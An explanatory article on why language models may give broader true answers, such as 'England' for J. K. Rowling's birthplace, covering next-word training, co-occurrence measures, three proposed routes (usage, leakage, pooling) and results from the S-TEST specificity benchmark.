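# How co-occurrence in training text can lead language models to common, less specific answers

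## What does it mean for a model to prefer a common but less specific answer?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text, and today's widely used chatbots are built on such models. A model can correctly complete the sentence "J. K. Rowling was born in" with Yate, which is a town, with Gloucestershire, the county around it, or with England. *Can Language Models Be Specific?* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to show why the choice matters. Someone who learns that Rowling was born in Yate can look up the town and find that it is in Gloucestershire, England, but someone who learns only that she was born in England cannot work out which town.

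A broad answer can be nearly useless, as when someone asks where Chicago is and is told that it is in the USA. But it can be the better answer when the speaker doesn't know a more specific one. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) describes a speaker who doesn't know a cyclist's birthplace and so calls him an Australian, giving up detail to stay truthful. The puzzle is why a model would give the broad answer when it has the narrower one stored. One explanation is that the model follows how often words appear together in its training text, where broad names appear more often than narrow ones.

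### How a model completes a sentence

Training starts with a stage called pretraining. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, the model works through an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next word. (Strictly these are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that really came next gets a higher probability. The penalty that training tries to lower is

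$$-\log p(\text{the actual next word}).$$

If the text reads "Toronto is located in Ontario" and the model had given "Ontario" a probability of 0.2, the penalty at that word is about 1.6, using natural logarithms. At a probability of 0.5, it would have been about 0.7. This procedure does not mark any sentences as facts. A pretrained model stores information about Toronto because doing so helped it predict text.

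A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a decoding method then picks one. Suppose that after "Toronto is located in" a model gives Canada 0.30 and Ontario 0.20, with the rest spread over thousands of other words. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, so the model would always answer "Canada" and never "Ontario". Jurafsky and Martin note that in practice large models usually draw a word at random according to the probabilities, which would give "Canada" about 30% of the time and "Ontario" about 20%. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors more probable words. At a temperature of 0.5 the 3:2 ratio between Canada and Ontario becomes 9:4, and as the temperature approaches zero the draw becomes greedy decoding. Saying that the model "prefers" Canada therefore means only that it gives Canada a higher probability than Ontario, possibly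 by a small margin.

Developers usually train a pretrained model further, first on examples of instructions with good responses and then on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. These later stages can change how much detail a chatbot gives, whatever the pretraining text was like.

The models described so far, including GPT, Claude and Llama, run from left to right and predict the missing word using only the words before the gap. A masked model such as BERT is trained, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, to predict a word hidden in the middle of a sentence from the words on both sides. Much of the research on specificity and co-occurrence used masked models. In "Toronto is located in ___." a masked model has the full stop as context and room for only one name, while a left-to-right model has no text after "in" and can write "Ontario, Canada". The forced choice between "Ontario"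 and "Canada" is therefore partly a product of the test.

### What makes one true answer more specific than another

Researchers who study stored facts usually write them as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Toronto, location, Ontario). To query a model, they put the relation into words, called a pattern, and leave the object for the model to supply. One relation can have many patterns, such as "is located in" and "lies in". An entity-completion prompt is an unfinished sentence about a named thing, such as "Toronto is located in", which the model completes with another name.

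Huang and colleagues define specificity through relations that carry over from one link of a chain to the next. Written out, such a relation *r* satisfies

$$(x, r, y) \land (y, r, z) \Rightarrow (x, r, z).$$

Toronto is in Ontario and Ontario is in Canada, so Toronto is in Canada. Ontario (*y*) is the more specific answer to where Toronto (*x*) is, and Canada (*z*) is the broader one. The S-TEST benchmark draws chains like this from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Chains about birthplaces combine two relations, a person's birthplace and that place's location. Rowling was born in Yate and Yate is in England, so Rowling was born in England. The same idea applies to occupations. A singer is a kind of musician, so "singer" is a more specific answer than "musician".

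This definition doesn't depend on how often an answer appears in text. London is a more specific birthplace than England because it lies within England, yet it is one of the most common place names in English. Less specific answers are often common, but the two properties are separate, and the co-occurrence explanation works only when an answer has both.

### Two kinds of co-occurrence

"Co-occurrence" can refer to at least two counts, which Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) distinguish in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*. Subject-object co-occurrence is how often the subject and a candidate answer appear together, whatever the text says about them, so "Toronto is not the capital of Canada" adds one to the count for Toronto and Canada. Pattern-object co-occurrence is how often a candidate appears with the wording of the relation,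 whatever the subject. The table gives invented numbers for a small body of text in which "Toronto" occurs in 2,000 sentences.

| Candidate | Sentences with "Toronto" and the candidate | Sentences with "is located in" and the candidate | All sentences with the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 300 | 40 | 1,500 |
| Canada | 500 | 900 | 20,000 |
| Montreal | 350 | 60 | 2,500 |
| United States | 120 | 2,000 | 60,000 |

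A model that relied on subject-object co-occurrence alone would complete "Toronto is located in" with "Canada". It would also rank Montreal above Ontario, since news about hockey and flights mentions the two cities in the same sentences. Because it ignores the pattern, it would complete "Toronto is a long way from" with "Canada" as well. A model that relied on pattern-object co-occurrence alone would answer "United States" for both Toronto and Nairobi. Elazar and colleagues also consider exact match, where the model reproduces an object from a whole sentence seen in training. Exact match would help with "Toronto is located in" but could fail on "Toronto lies in".

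The answer that co-occurs most with a subject can depend on how co-occurrence is measured, so a claim that models follow co-occurrence needs to specify the measure. Elazar and colleagues count pairs within a sentence, while Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, count them within a document, so two names can count as a pair even if they are pages apart. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, divide the number of articles that contain both names by the number that contain either. The same division on the invented sentences gives about 9 per cent for Ontario and about 2 per cent for Canada, so Ontario is more closely associated with Toronto by this measure, even though Canada has the larger raw count.

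### Broader answers, generic phrases and common wrong answers

A model can miss the specific answer in several ways, and the literature does not always separate them.

Srinivas and colleagues use the example of Allan Peiper, an Australian cyclist born in Victoria. If a model completes "Allan Peiper was born in" with "Australia", it has given a broader answer, which is true and contains the specific one. If it writes "his hometown", it has given a generic phrase, which would be true of anybody and names no place. Kang and Choi report a case where the model's answer was common but wrong, rather than less specific. They asked GPT-J, an open left-to-right model with six billion parameters, where Tim Mitchell was born, and it chose London instead of the correct answer, Detroit. In its training text, Tim Mitchell appears with Detroit in 19 documents and with London in 246.

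The line between broader answers and empty ones is unclear in at least one case, when an answer is so broad that it no longer depends on the subject. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) lists acceptable answers from fine to coarse, so the actress Fiona Lewis was born in Westcliff-on-Sea, in Essex, in England. The paper rejects "Earth" as trivial, because a model could produce it from "Where was [X] born?" with the name blanked out. Earth still fits the chain definition of a broader answer, though it is as empty as "his hometown".

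Evidence about one of these outcomes can mislead readers about another. Srinivas and colleagues found that the models they tested overwhelmingly produced specific completions, even for people who do not exist. But they count a completion as specific when it commits to a named entity, so "Australia" would seem to qualify as easily as "Victoria". Their result is about whether models give names or generic phrases, and it doesn't rule out a preference for the broader of two true names.

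Common wrong answers are a misleading guide to common but less specific ones. If a model answers London when the correct answer is Detroit, it has got a fact wrong, and a lopsided co-occurrence count is an obvious possible cause. But a model that says Toronto is in Canada, rather than Ontario, is still correct. The training text says many times that Toronto is in Canada, and a model that knew exactly where Toronto is could still give that answer. Kang and Choi's example therefore makes it plausible that counts can override a fact, but it doesn't show that they determine which of two facts a model gives. Scoring methods also tend to hide broader answers. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), for instance, graders separately label answers that are correct at a different level of detail, and the accuracy score leaves those answers out.

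### When is a correlation spurious?

Papers on this subject often call co-occurrence a spurious correlation. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) notes that the term often has no formal definition, and describes the common intuition as features that are useful in the training data but unreliable in general. In entity completion, a spurious correlation is a pattern that helps predict training text but does not express the relation the prompt asks about. Wang and colleagues give the example of surnames ending in "-kov", which often go with Russian birthplaces, so a model can guess a birthplace from a surname without knowing anything else about the person.

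Co-occurrence can be useful evidence about the right answer. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate features that have no bearing on the answer, like the punctuation in a review, from features that a reader needs but that don't determine the answer alone, like the word "not". The association between Toronto and Canada is much closer to the second kind. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) uses co-occurrence counts as a weak signal that a generated sentence is true. Elazar and colleagues add that if a model's training text never gave Enrico Fermi's birthplace, guessing Rome from his Italian name is reasonable. They object to relying on the association when the training text does contain the fact, because the model could have learned the relation but may not have.

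### The hypothesis in a form that could fail

According to the co-occurrence explanation, a model given a prompt such as "Toronto is located in" encodes the more specific answer, "Ontario", but responds with "Canada". It would respond with "Ontario" if the co-occurrence counts were different.

"Encodes" needs a definition that does not depend on what the model happens to answer. Calderon and colleagues supply one based on behaviour. For a question or unfinished text *q*, they take several responses and compute

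$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q},$$

where *c* is the number of correct responses and *i* the number of incorrect ones. A model encodes a fact if *g* exceeds one half on at least one task that recreates the setting in which the fact originally appeared, for example the source article cut off just before the answer. Recall is harder: the model has to produce the fact when somebody plainly asks. Calderon and colleagues set a strict standard for it, with *g* above one half on every one of four questions, two of which run backwards from object to subject. A fact can pass the first test and fail the second, and the co-occurrence explanation places Ontario in exactly that position. If the model cannot produce Ontario even with the article in front of it, there is no hidden specific answer to explain, and Canada may be the most it has. One would expect this most often with long-tail facts, those that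 appear rarely in the training text.

Many experiments compare only the probabilities of two chosen names, which does not show that the model would answer "Canada". A model may assign "Canada" a higher probability than "Ontario" but output neither when generating freely, because the most likely next word is "the".

The remaining claim is about how the model would answer if the counts were different, which nobody has observed. Elazar and colleagues illustrate the idea with Barack Obama, whose name in their example shares more sentences with Chicago than with any other place. They ask what the same model would have answered about his birthplace if it had been trained on text where his name appeared most often with Washington. The equivalent test for Toronto would need text with fewer sentences that pair it with Canada and more that pair it with Ontario, but with the same information about where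 Toronto is. That is hard to arrange because some of the sentences that pair Toronto with Canada also state that Toronto is in Canada, so deleting them to lower the count also removes evidence for that fact.

Without a test of that kind, the answer "Canada" could have other explanations. Later training may have rewarded answers that name a country rather than a province. Or the model may give Ontario and Quebec similar probabilities, in which case "Canada" is a sensible output because it is true either way.

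## How could ordinary training produce this preference?

Pretraining lowers the penalty on the next word, and the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. To see why, take a prompt that appears many times in the training text, and let $p_a$ be the share of those cases in which the answer $a$ comes next. If the model gives that answer a probability of $q_a$, its average penalty after the prompt is

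$$-\sum_a p_a \log q_a \;=\; -\sum_a p_a \log p_a \;+\; \sum_a p_a \log \frac{p_a}{q_a}.$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which measures how varied the continuations are and doesn't depend on the model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the model and the text. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q_a = p_a$ for every answer, so neither term favors detailed answers. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) splits the loss over a whole training set into the same two terms.

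A real network cannot keep a separate tally for each prompt, so it only approximates this ideal. Evidence suggests that pretrained models come fairly close on average. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, meaning that when their confidence was about 70%, they were right about 70% of the time. They propose that training makes the easy changes that reduce a model's loss. If a model were 70% confident on questions it got right only 60% of the time, lowering that confidence would reduce its loss. But calibration is an average over many questions, so a calibrated model could still give "England" too much probability for one person and too little for another.

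Matching the text can lead to "England" by at least three routes, which differ in whether co-occurrence is to blame.

### Usage: writers may name the country more often

In an invented example, "J. K. Rowling was born in" appears 100 times in the training text, followed by England 55 times, Yate 30 times and Gloucestershire 15 times. The model gets its lowest average penalty, about 0.97, by giving the three names probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. Swapping the probabilities of England and Yate would raise the penalty to 1.13. Giving England 0.98 and splitting the rest evenly between the other two would raise it to 2.08, so training also discourages too strong a preference for England.

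Greedy decoding then turns a 55% share of the text into 100% of the answers. The network itself might also amplify the difference. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) shows mathematically that recommender systems built on transformers, the network design behind most language models, can magnify small differences in frequency. However, the analysis is about products and songs, and usage can produce "England" without this effect.

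All 100 sentences state where Rowling was born, and the model has learned how people usually put it, so its answer is not spurious. But what people usually write is not a neutral record of the world. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) discuss reporting bias, the tendency of texts to pass over ordinary facts and dwell on unusual ones. A writer may likewise leave out Yate because few readers have heard of it.

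Language models are trained to predict which name comes next, and this can differ sharply from which names co-occur most often. The sentence "J. K. Rowling was born in Yate, Gloucestershire, England" adds one to Rowling's co-occurrence count with each of the three places, but it trains the model to predict "Yate" after "born in". If every biography gave her birthplace this way, Rowling would co-occur with England as often as with Yate, and the model would still answer "Yate".

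### Leakage: sentences about other things may affect the answer

A model could learn from sentences about Rowling's birth to associate it with Yate, and still answer "England" because of sentences on other subjects. In a second set of invented counts, ten sentences say where she was born, eight naming Yate and two naming England. Those sentences alone would give Yate a share of 0.8 and England 0.2. Across all the sentences that mention her, England appears in 400 and Yate in 10, because England also comes up in sentences about her publishers and readers. These counts would give England a share of 400/410, or about 0.976, and Yate about 0.024.

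Suppose the model blends these two estimates, with a weight $w$ on the birth sentences:

$$P(\text{England}) = 0.2w + 0.976(1-w), \qquad P(\text{Yate}) = 0.8w + 0.024(1-w).$$

The two probabilities are equal when $0.6w = 0.951(1-w)$, which gives $w \approx 0.61$. England is more probable whenever $w$ is lower. So the model could put 60% of the weight on the sentences that bear on the question and still give the broader answer.

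The threshold depends on how the blend works. Neural networks usually add scores before converting them to probabilities, which amounts to multiplying odds. The birth sentences favor Yate by 4 to 1, and all the sentences together favor England by 40 to 1. If the model combines these odds with the same weights, it favors England whenever $w$ is below about 0.73.

Training discourages this kind of blending, since with $w$ at one half, the average penalty on the ten birth sentences would be about 0.82 instead of 0.50. But ten sentences are a tiny part of the training text, so their influence may be too weak to remove the effect, especially if the prompt uses wording that none of them contains.

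McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, give a general reason to expect something like leakage. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximizes

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output}).$$

The model's estimates of how well each output fits the input are noisy, so several outputs remain plausible even when a task has one right answer, and the more common one gains an advantage. If the estimates were perfect, how common an output is would not affect the answer to such a task. McCoy and colleagues tested this with a simple cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. In one case, it wrote that names were "changed" for security reasons when the message said "chanted".

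The cipher results show that common text can displace a correct answer, but the common answers in those results were wrong. They also concern an output's overall probability, whereas the Rowling example depends on how often England appears with her. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a framework that fits this example better. It multiplies how often a candidate occurs in the corpus by how often the task occurs with that candidate, and treats the product as the model's starting expectation. A candidate is a "shortcut key" if this expectation favors it even though the evidence in the prompt favors another.

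Of the three routes, only leakage relies on a spurious correlation in the strict sense, because most of the 400 sentences don't mention Rowling's birth. The answer "England" is true, but the same process could produce "Edinburgh", where Rowling has long lived, if that name appeared with hers most often.

### Pooling: one country competes with many towns

A model may be uncertain about the town where someone was born but not about the country. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 70% of sentences about the births of English people name a town and 30% name the country. If a model has narrowed Rowling's birthplace to ten equally likely English towns, it should give each town 7% and England 30%, so greedy decoding gives "England". If it had narrowed the birthplace to Yate alone, it would give Yate 70%.

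In this example, the training text names a town 70% of the time and England 30% of the time, yet England is still the model's most likely answer. Because the model has only weakly learned which town is correct, it splits the 70% among the possible towns, while England keeps its 30% whichever town is correct.

This can happen even when the model has partly learned which town is correct. Yate overtakes England only when it gets more than 3/7, or about 43%, of the probability that goes to towns. With 40% of that probability, Yate would get 28% overall and lose narrowly to England's 30%. Yet the same model would pick Yate correctly from a list of towns. Researchers who tested it with such a list could therefore conclude that it had firmly learned the fact but failed to state it, when it had given Yate only a moderate probability.

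Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on artificial biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, employer and four other attributes. To rule out memorized sentences, they tested the models with wordings not seen in training for that person. The models first learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall. Their performance then plateaued at the level of an ideal model that knows these overall shares but nothing about any particular person. They learned who was born where only after this plateau, which lasted longer when there were more people to learn about.

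Under greedy decoding, a model on that plateau would give everyone the most common birthplace and be wrong for most of them. Pooling requires an intermediate state, in which the model has learned that Rowling was born in England but not that she was born in Yate. The artificial biographies gave only one birthplace per person, such as Shanghai, so the experiment could not show whether models pass through this state.

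The experiment also produced evidence against pooling. As soon as the models learned facts about individuals, they began making overconfident predictions about people who weren't in their training data. Such a model would put most of its probability on one town, probably the wrong one, instead of giving ten towns 7% each. But Nakkiran and colleagues found that much larger models were well calibrated, so pooling remains plausible for them.

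When memory is weak, the decoding method strongly affects the answer. With ten equally likely towns, greedy decoding always gives the true answer "England". Sampling gives the right town 7% of the time, a wrong town 63% of the time and England 30% of the time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a general result about such errors in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

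Later training can make a model less likely to give the broader answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models mark answers either right or wrong, which rewards a precise guess such as "September 30" over a safe one such as "Sometime in autumn". If a grader accepts only the town, a guess among ten towns scores 0.1 on average and "England" scores 0, but "England" scores 1 if the grader accepts any true answer. So whether later training makes a model more or less specific can depend on what its graders accept.

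### How to tell the routes apart

In all three examples, the model can answer "England" and England can also appear often with Rowling, so a correlation between counts and answers cannot show which route produced the answer. Changing the counts, the wording or the model's memory could distinguish the routes, because each would lead to different results.

| Change | Usage predicts | Leakage predicts | Pooling predicts |
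|---|---|---|---|
| **Counts:** remove most sentences that link Rowling to England without mentioning her birth | Still "England" | A shift to "Yate" | Still "England" |
| **Wording:** ask for "the town of" her birth | "Yate" | Whichever town appears most with her, perhaps a wrong one | A guess, right one time in ten |
| **Memory:** add sentences naming Yate in other wordings | Still "England" after the original wording | A shift towards "Yate" | "Yate" |

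These are predictions for pure cases, and a real model may combine all three. Weak memory, for example, could leave more room for leakage.

The counts may also have to change a great deal before the answer does. In the leakage example with $w$ at one half, England stays ahead until the number of sentences linking it to Rowling falls from 400 to below 40. Removing 200 of them would lower England's probability only from about 0.59 to 0.58. A researcher who removed half the sentences and saw the same answer could wrongly conclude that co-occurrence had no effect. That is a reason to measure changes in probability as well as in the answer. It also complicates the causal estimates that Elazar and colleagues and others have attempted.

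Another clue is how often the training text mentions a fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models were more likely to recall facts that appeared more often. If pooling is common, models should give broader answers mostly for people whose birthplaces the text rarely mentions. Leakage could produce the same pattern, because these people have few birth sentences to counterbalance everything else written about them. Usage could lead models to give "England" as the birthplace of even a very famous person.

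### Are broader names really more frequent?

Usage and leakage both require the broader name to be more frequent, at least in the relevant sentences. The idea that general words are more common goes back at least to *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval* (Spärck Jones, 1972), which is about the labels that libraries and search systems attach to documents. If an index uses "beverage" in place of "tea", "coffee" and "cocoa", the broader label will apply to more documents than any of the three would.

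In that example the index uses either the broad label or the narrow ones. Spärck Jones set aside the case in which all four are available, but anyone writing ordinary text has all four. Someone writing about tea doesn't need the word "beverage", just as a biographer can write "Yate" and leave out "England". So a broad word isn't necessarily used more often just because it could apply in more places.

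Spärck Jones then proposed measuring a term's specificity by the number of documents it appears in, regardless of its meaning. Matches on rare terms would then count for more in a search. In a collection of 200 documents, a term found in 90 of them would have a weight of 2, and one found in three would have a weight of 7. According to the web page *Inverse Document Frequency*, the paper defined the weighting scheme now known by that name. The scheme isn't evidence that general words are frequent, because it defines specific terms as rare. Spärck Jones expected vaguer terms to be more common generally, but called the behavior of individual terms "unpredictable". The most frequent terms in the paper's collections were not always general. In a collection about information science, the most common term was the stem "index-", which appeared in 199 of 797 documents.

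Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, compared the frequency of general and specific verbs. They used pairs from WordNet, a database that records which words are kinds of which others. "Whisper", for instance, is a way to "talk". The general verbs were about three times as frequent on average, but a few extremely common verbs could account for much of the difference.

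The link between generality and frequency also seems to reverse for the most general words. In *Smoothing Entailment Graphs with Language Models*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2022) draw on psychological work about "basic level" categories, the everyday ones that children learn early, such as "dog". Words below this level are rarer because they are specialized, and words above it, such as "mammal", are rarer because they are too abstract for daily use. If place names behave similarly, a model that followed frequency would answer at some middle level, such as "England", and seldom say "Europe".

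How often a place is mentioned also depends on how much people write about it, whether it is a city or a country. Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, found that models give too little probability to certain countries, mostly ones that the training text seldom mentions. For a person born in an often-mentioned city such as London, choosing the more frequent answer might well give the more specific one. Huang and colleagues used a related rule, always choosing the less frequent of two true answers, as a baseline for S-TEST.

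### Do models treat frequency as a sign of generality?

If general words tend to be more common, a model could use frequency as a stand-in for generality. Researchers have tested this on natural language inference, in which a model reads one statement, the premise, and judges whether another, the hypothesis, follows from it. "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" implies "whiskey contains alcohol", but not the reverse. "Contains" is more general and more frequent than "consists chiefly of", so a model could judge both directions correctly by checking which expression is more common.

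McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, looked for this shortcut in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one, so that the hypothesis should no longer follow. They also replaced names with placeholders such as "location X", to stop the models from relying on remembered facts. They measured how frequent each verb phrase was in Google's collection of digitized books. The three models were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly accept the inference when the hypothesis had the more frequent verb phrase as when the premise did. LLaMA and PaLM had received only pretraining, so the effect does not depend on later training.

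Part of the gap may come from the test itself. In a manual check, 9.6% of the random premises did imply the hypothesis. True implications usually run from specific to general, and so from rarer to more common wording. These accidental cases would therefore fall mostly among the pairs where the models appeared more biased.

The effect was weaker when the original names were present, so it may also be weaker for prompts such as "Toronto is located in", which always contain a name. This finding fits the idea that general frequencies influence the model more when it has less specific information.

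Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer models, using items with their original premises. On a measure where 100 is perfect, Llama-3-8B scored 74.0 when frequency pointed to the right answer and 61.7 when it pointed to the wrong one. The much larger Llama-3-70B scored 84.3 and 70.6. Further training on inference examples widened the gap in all four models tested, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models came to rely more on frequency. The scores could also mean that the training mainly helped on items where frequency pointed to the right answer. Llama-3-8B rose to 85.2 on those items and stayed almost level, at 62.5, on the others, where two of the four models got slightly worse and two slightly better.

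In all these tests, the model judges whether one given statement implies another and does not choose which word to write. A model could therefore accept too many inferences from specific to general and still say "Yate" when asked about Rowling.

Studies of text generation give mixed evidence that models favor common words. *Machine Translationese* (2021) starts from the hypothesis that translation systems favor common words over rarer synonyms, and McKenna and colleagues cite it as evidence that translations are less specific than their originals. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 language models in categories such as vegetables. In just 14 of 96 categories, the most popular answer was also the one that appears most often in general text. "Potato" is a more frequent word than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. Within categories, models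 tended to give more frequent words more often, but the correlation was modest, averaging 0.30.

The census is evidence against the simplest idea, that models just output common words. It is weaker evidence about the Rowling example, because "potato" is no broader than "carrot" and the census prompts named no subject. The census also counted words in text generally, whereas usage depends on what follows a particular prompt and leakage depends on what appears with a particular person. England could be the most frequent name both after the prompt and alongside Rowling even if overall word frequency had no effect.

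Later training may also add a preference for common words. At this stage, developers often score a chatbot's responses with a reward model trained on people's judgements. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that all ten reward models tested gave higher scores to more frequent words on a prompt built around the word "best". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain the result. After an adjustment for how positive each word was, the effect remained in only two of the ten models on the "best" prompt, but in eight on the "worst" prompt.

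## Do models choose the broader answer when both are true?

The most direct evidence comes from S-TEST, the Wikidata benchmark that supplied the first section's definition of specificity. Huang and colleagues ran it on five models from 2018 and 2019: GPT-2, which processes text from left to right, and four masked models, the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. These models are old and small (RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million parameters, against six billion for GPT-J), so the results don't describe current chatbots. But none of the five was later trained on instructions or human preferences, so their answers reflect pretraining alone.

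### How the test works

Wikidata stores a fact such as "Toronto is in Ontario" as a link between two entries. Huang and colleagues started from a subject, followed chains of up to five links, and recorded the distance to each object. If one chain reached an object in two links and another in three, its distance was the average, 2.5. They paired objects whose distances differed by at least one and counted the nearer object as the more specific answer. The benchmark has more than 20,000 pairs, with up to 5,000 for each of five relations.

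| Relation | Prompt | Specific answer | Broader answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | John G. Bennett was born in ___. | London | England |
| Occupation | Jenny Burton is a ___ by profession. | singer | musician |
| Location | Carey River is located in ___. | Victoria | Australia |
| Category | Tracking ship is a subclass of ___. | vessel | vehicle |
| Part of a whole | Hard palate is part of ___. | mouth | head |

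Every answer in S-TEST had to be a single token in the vocabularies of all five models, which have about 18,000 tokens in common. This lets a masked model fill one gap with one name, but it excludes any name that a model splits into several tokens, and most such names are rare. The specific answers therefore tend to be well known, like London, rather than obscure, like Yate.

For each relation *r*, the score is the share of pairs in which the specific answer gets the higher probability:

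$$p_r = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } P(\text{specific}) > P(\text{broader})}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

A score of 50% means no preference. A narrow win counts as much as a wide one, so the score measures how often a model prefers the specific answer but not how strongly. A model can also "prefer" London to England while ranking both below Paris.

Human annotators checked 400 of the pairs and picked the more specific answer about 97% of the time. Their instructions asked for the more specific name, so this figure tests the benchmark's labels and doesn't show which name people would normally use. Some labels look wrong. In *Granuscore*, Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) decided not to use S-TEST partly because it can rank Mexico as more specific than Colombia. Such pairs can occur because the benchmark compares the two places' distances from the subject without requiring one place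 to contain the other. The annotators' results suggest that these pairs are uncommon.

### A weak preference for the specific answer, except for locations

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the specific answer won. The last row gives the score for a rule that always picks whichever answer appears less often in Wikipedia.

| | Birthplace | Occupation | Location | Category | Part of a whole | Average |
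|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60 | 57 | 48 | 58 | 61 | 57 |
| BERT-Base | 61 | 70 | 49 | 68 | 67 | 63 |
| BERT-Large | 57 | 72 | 42 | 77 | 67 | 63 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 54 | 62 | 50 | 62 | 59 | 57 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 42 | 71 | 43 | 81 | 59 | 59 |
| *Less frequent answer* | 86 | 53 | 95 | 51 | 50 | 67 |

On average, the models preferred the specific answer in 57 to 63% of pairs. Huang and colleagues call this preference slight and consider it reasonable because pretraining does not reward one level of detail over another.

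Location is the exception, because no model scored above 50%, but only BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large clearly favored the broader place. With 5,000 pairs, chance could move a score by about 1.4 points in either direction, and probably by more, because names such as "Australia" recur in many pairs. The two base models show no preference on location, and GPT-2 shows at most a faint one. For birthplaces, RoBERTa-Large again favored the broader answer, while the other four models favored the specific one.

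So these models had no general habit of answering "Canada" when "Ontario" was also correct. Even for locations, they chose the specific name more than 40% of the time.

The models also tended to be specific about the same relations. The correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.80 across all pairs, though each correlation was based on only five scores per model. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models agree because they learned from overlapping text. If so, the preferences come from what people write rather than from the design of a particular model.

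### How much of the preference comes from the wording?

To find out why the models preferred one answer or the other, Huang and colleagues tested the two halves of the prompt separately.

In one test, Huang and colleagues hid the subject, so that the prompt became "___ is located in ___", and compared the model's scores for the specific and broader answers in the second gap. They call this score "naturalness". Without the subject, the model can use only the wording of the prompt, so it produces a single ranking of names, and that ranking determines which answer scores higher in every location pair.

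The other test removes the wording and keeps the names. A language model represents text internally as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Huang and colleagues averaged the vectors from a model's final layer to get one vector for each name, and then measured how closely the subject's vector *u* pointed in the same direction as an answer's vector *v*:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

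The specific answer wins if its cosine similarity to the subject is higher. Huang and colleagues call this score "relatedness".

The next table compares both tests with the full prompt, again as the percentage of pairs that the specific answer won.

| | Location: full prompt | Location: subject hidden | Location: similarity | Birthplace: full prompt | Birthplace: subject hidden | Birthplace: similarity |
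|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 48 | 11 | 83 | 60 | 46 | 69 |
| BERT-Base | 49 | 5 | 76 | 61 | 65 | 75 |
| BERT-Large | 42 | 10 | 56 | 57 | 66 | 54 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 50 | 23 | 66 | 54 | 45 | 69 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 43 | 4 | 35 | 42 | 31 | 48 |

With the subject hidden, models chose the specific location only 4 to 23% of the time. Naming the subject raised the score by 27 to 44 points, depending on the model. For locations, the words "is located in" therefore seem to lead models towards the broader answer, while the subject seems to lead them towards the specific one.

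This is the opposite of the leakage example in the previous section, where text about J. K. Rowling pulled the model towards "England". It fits pattern-object co-occurrence better, since names such as "Australia" may often follow "is located in" in the training text.

But the rise in location scores when the subject is named may not show that the models know where anything is. If each subject shuffled a model's ranking of names at random, the scores would still move from 5 or 10% towards 50%, and no location score rose above 50%. The category relation gives stronger evidence that subjects can favor specific answers. Naming the subject raised BERT-Large's score from 49 to 77% and RoBERTa-Large's from 44 to 81%, and random shuffling could not raise a score that far above 50%.

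Two birthplace results show the opposite pattern. When the prompt did not name the person, BERT-Base and BERT-Large chose the specific birthplace in 65% and 66% of pairs, respectively. When it did, they chose it in 61% and 57%. Either leakage or random shuffling would produce a drop like this.

The contrast between the two relations suggests that usage matters. Huang and colleagues propose that people naturally describe some things in more detail than others, and give "was born in Honolulu, Hawaii" as the kind of sentence that would teach a model to name a specific birthplace. The test format may also matter, because masked models are given a full stop right after the gap, which rules out "Honolulu, Hawaii". But GPT-2's input doesn't include that full stop, and its location score was close to those of the other models, so the format is probably not the main cause.

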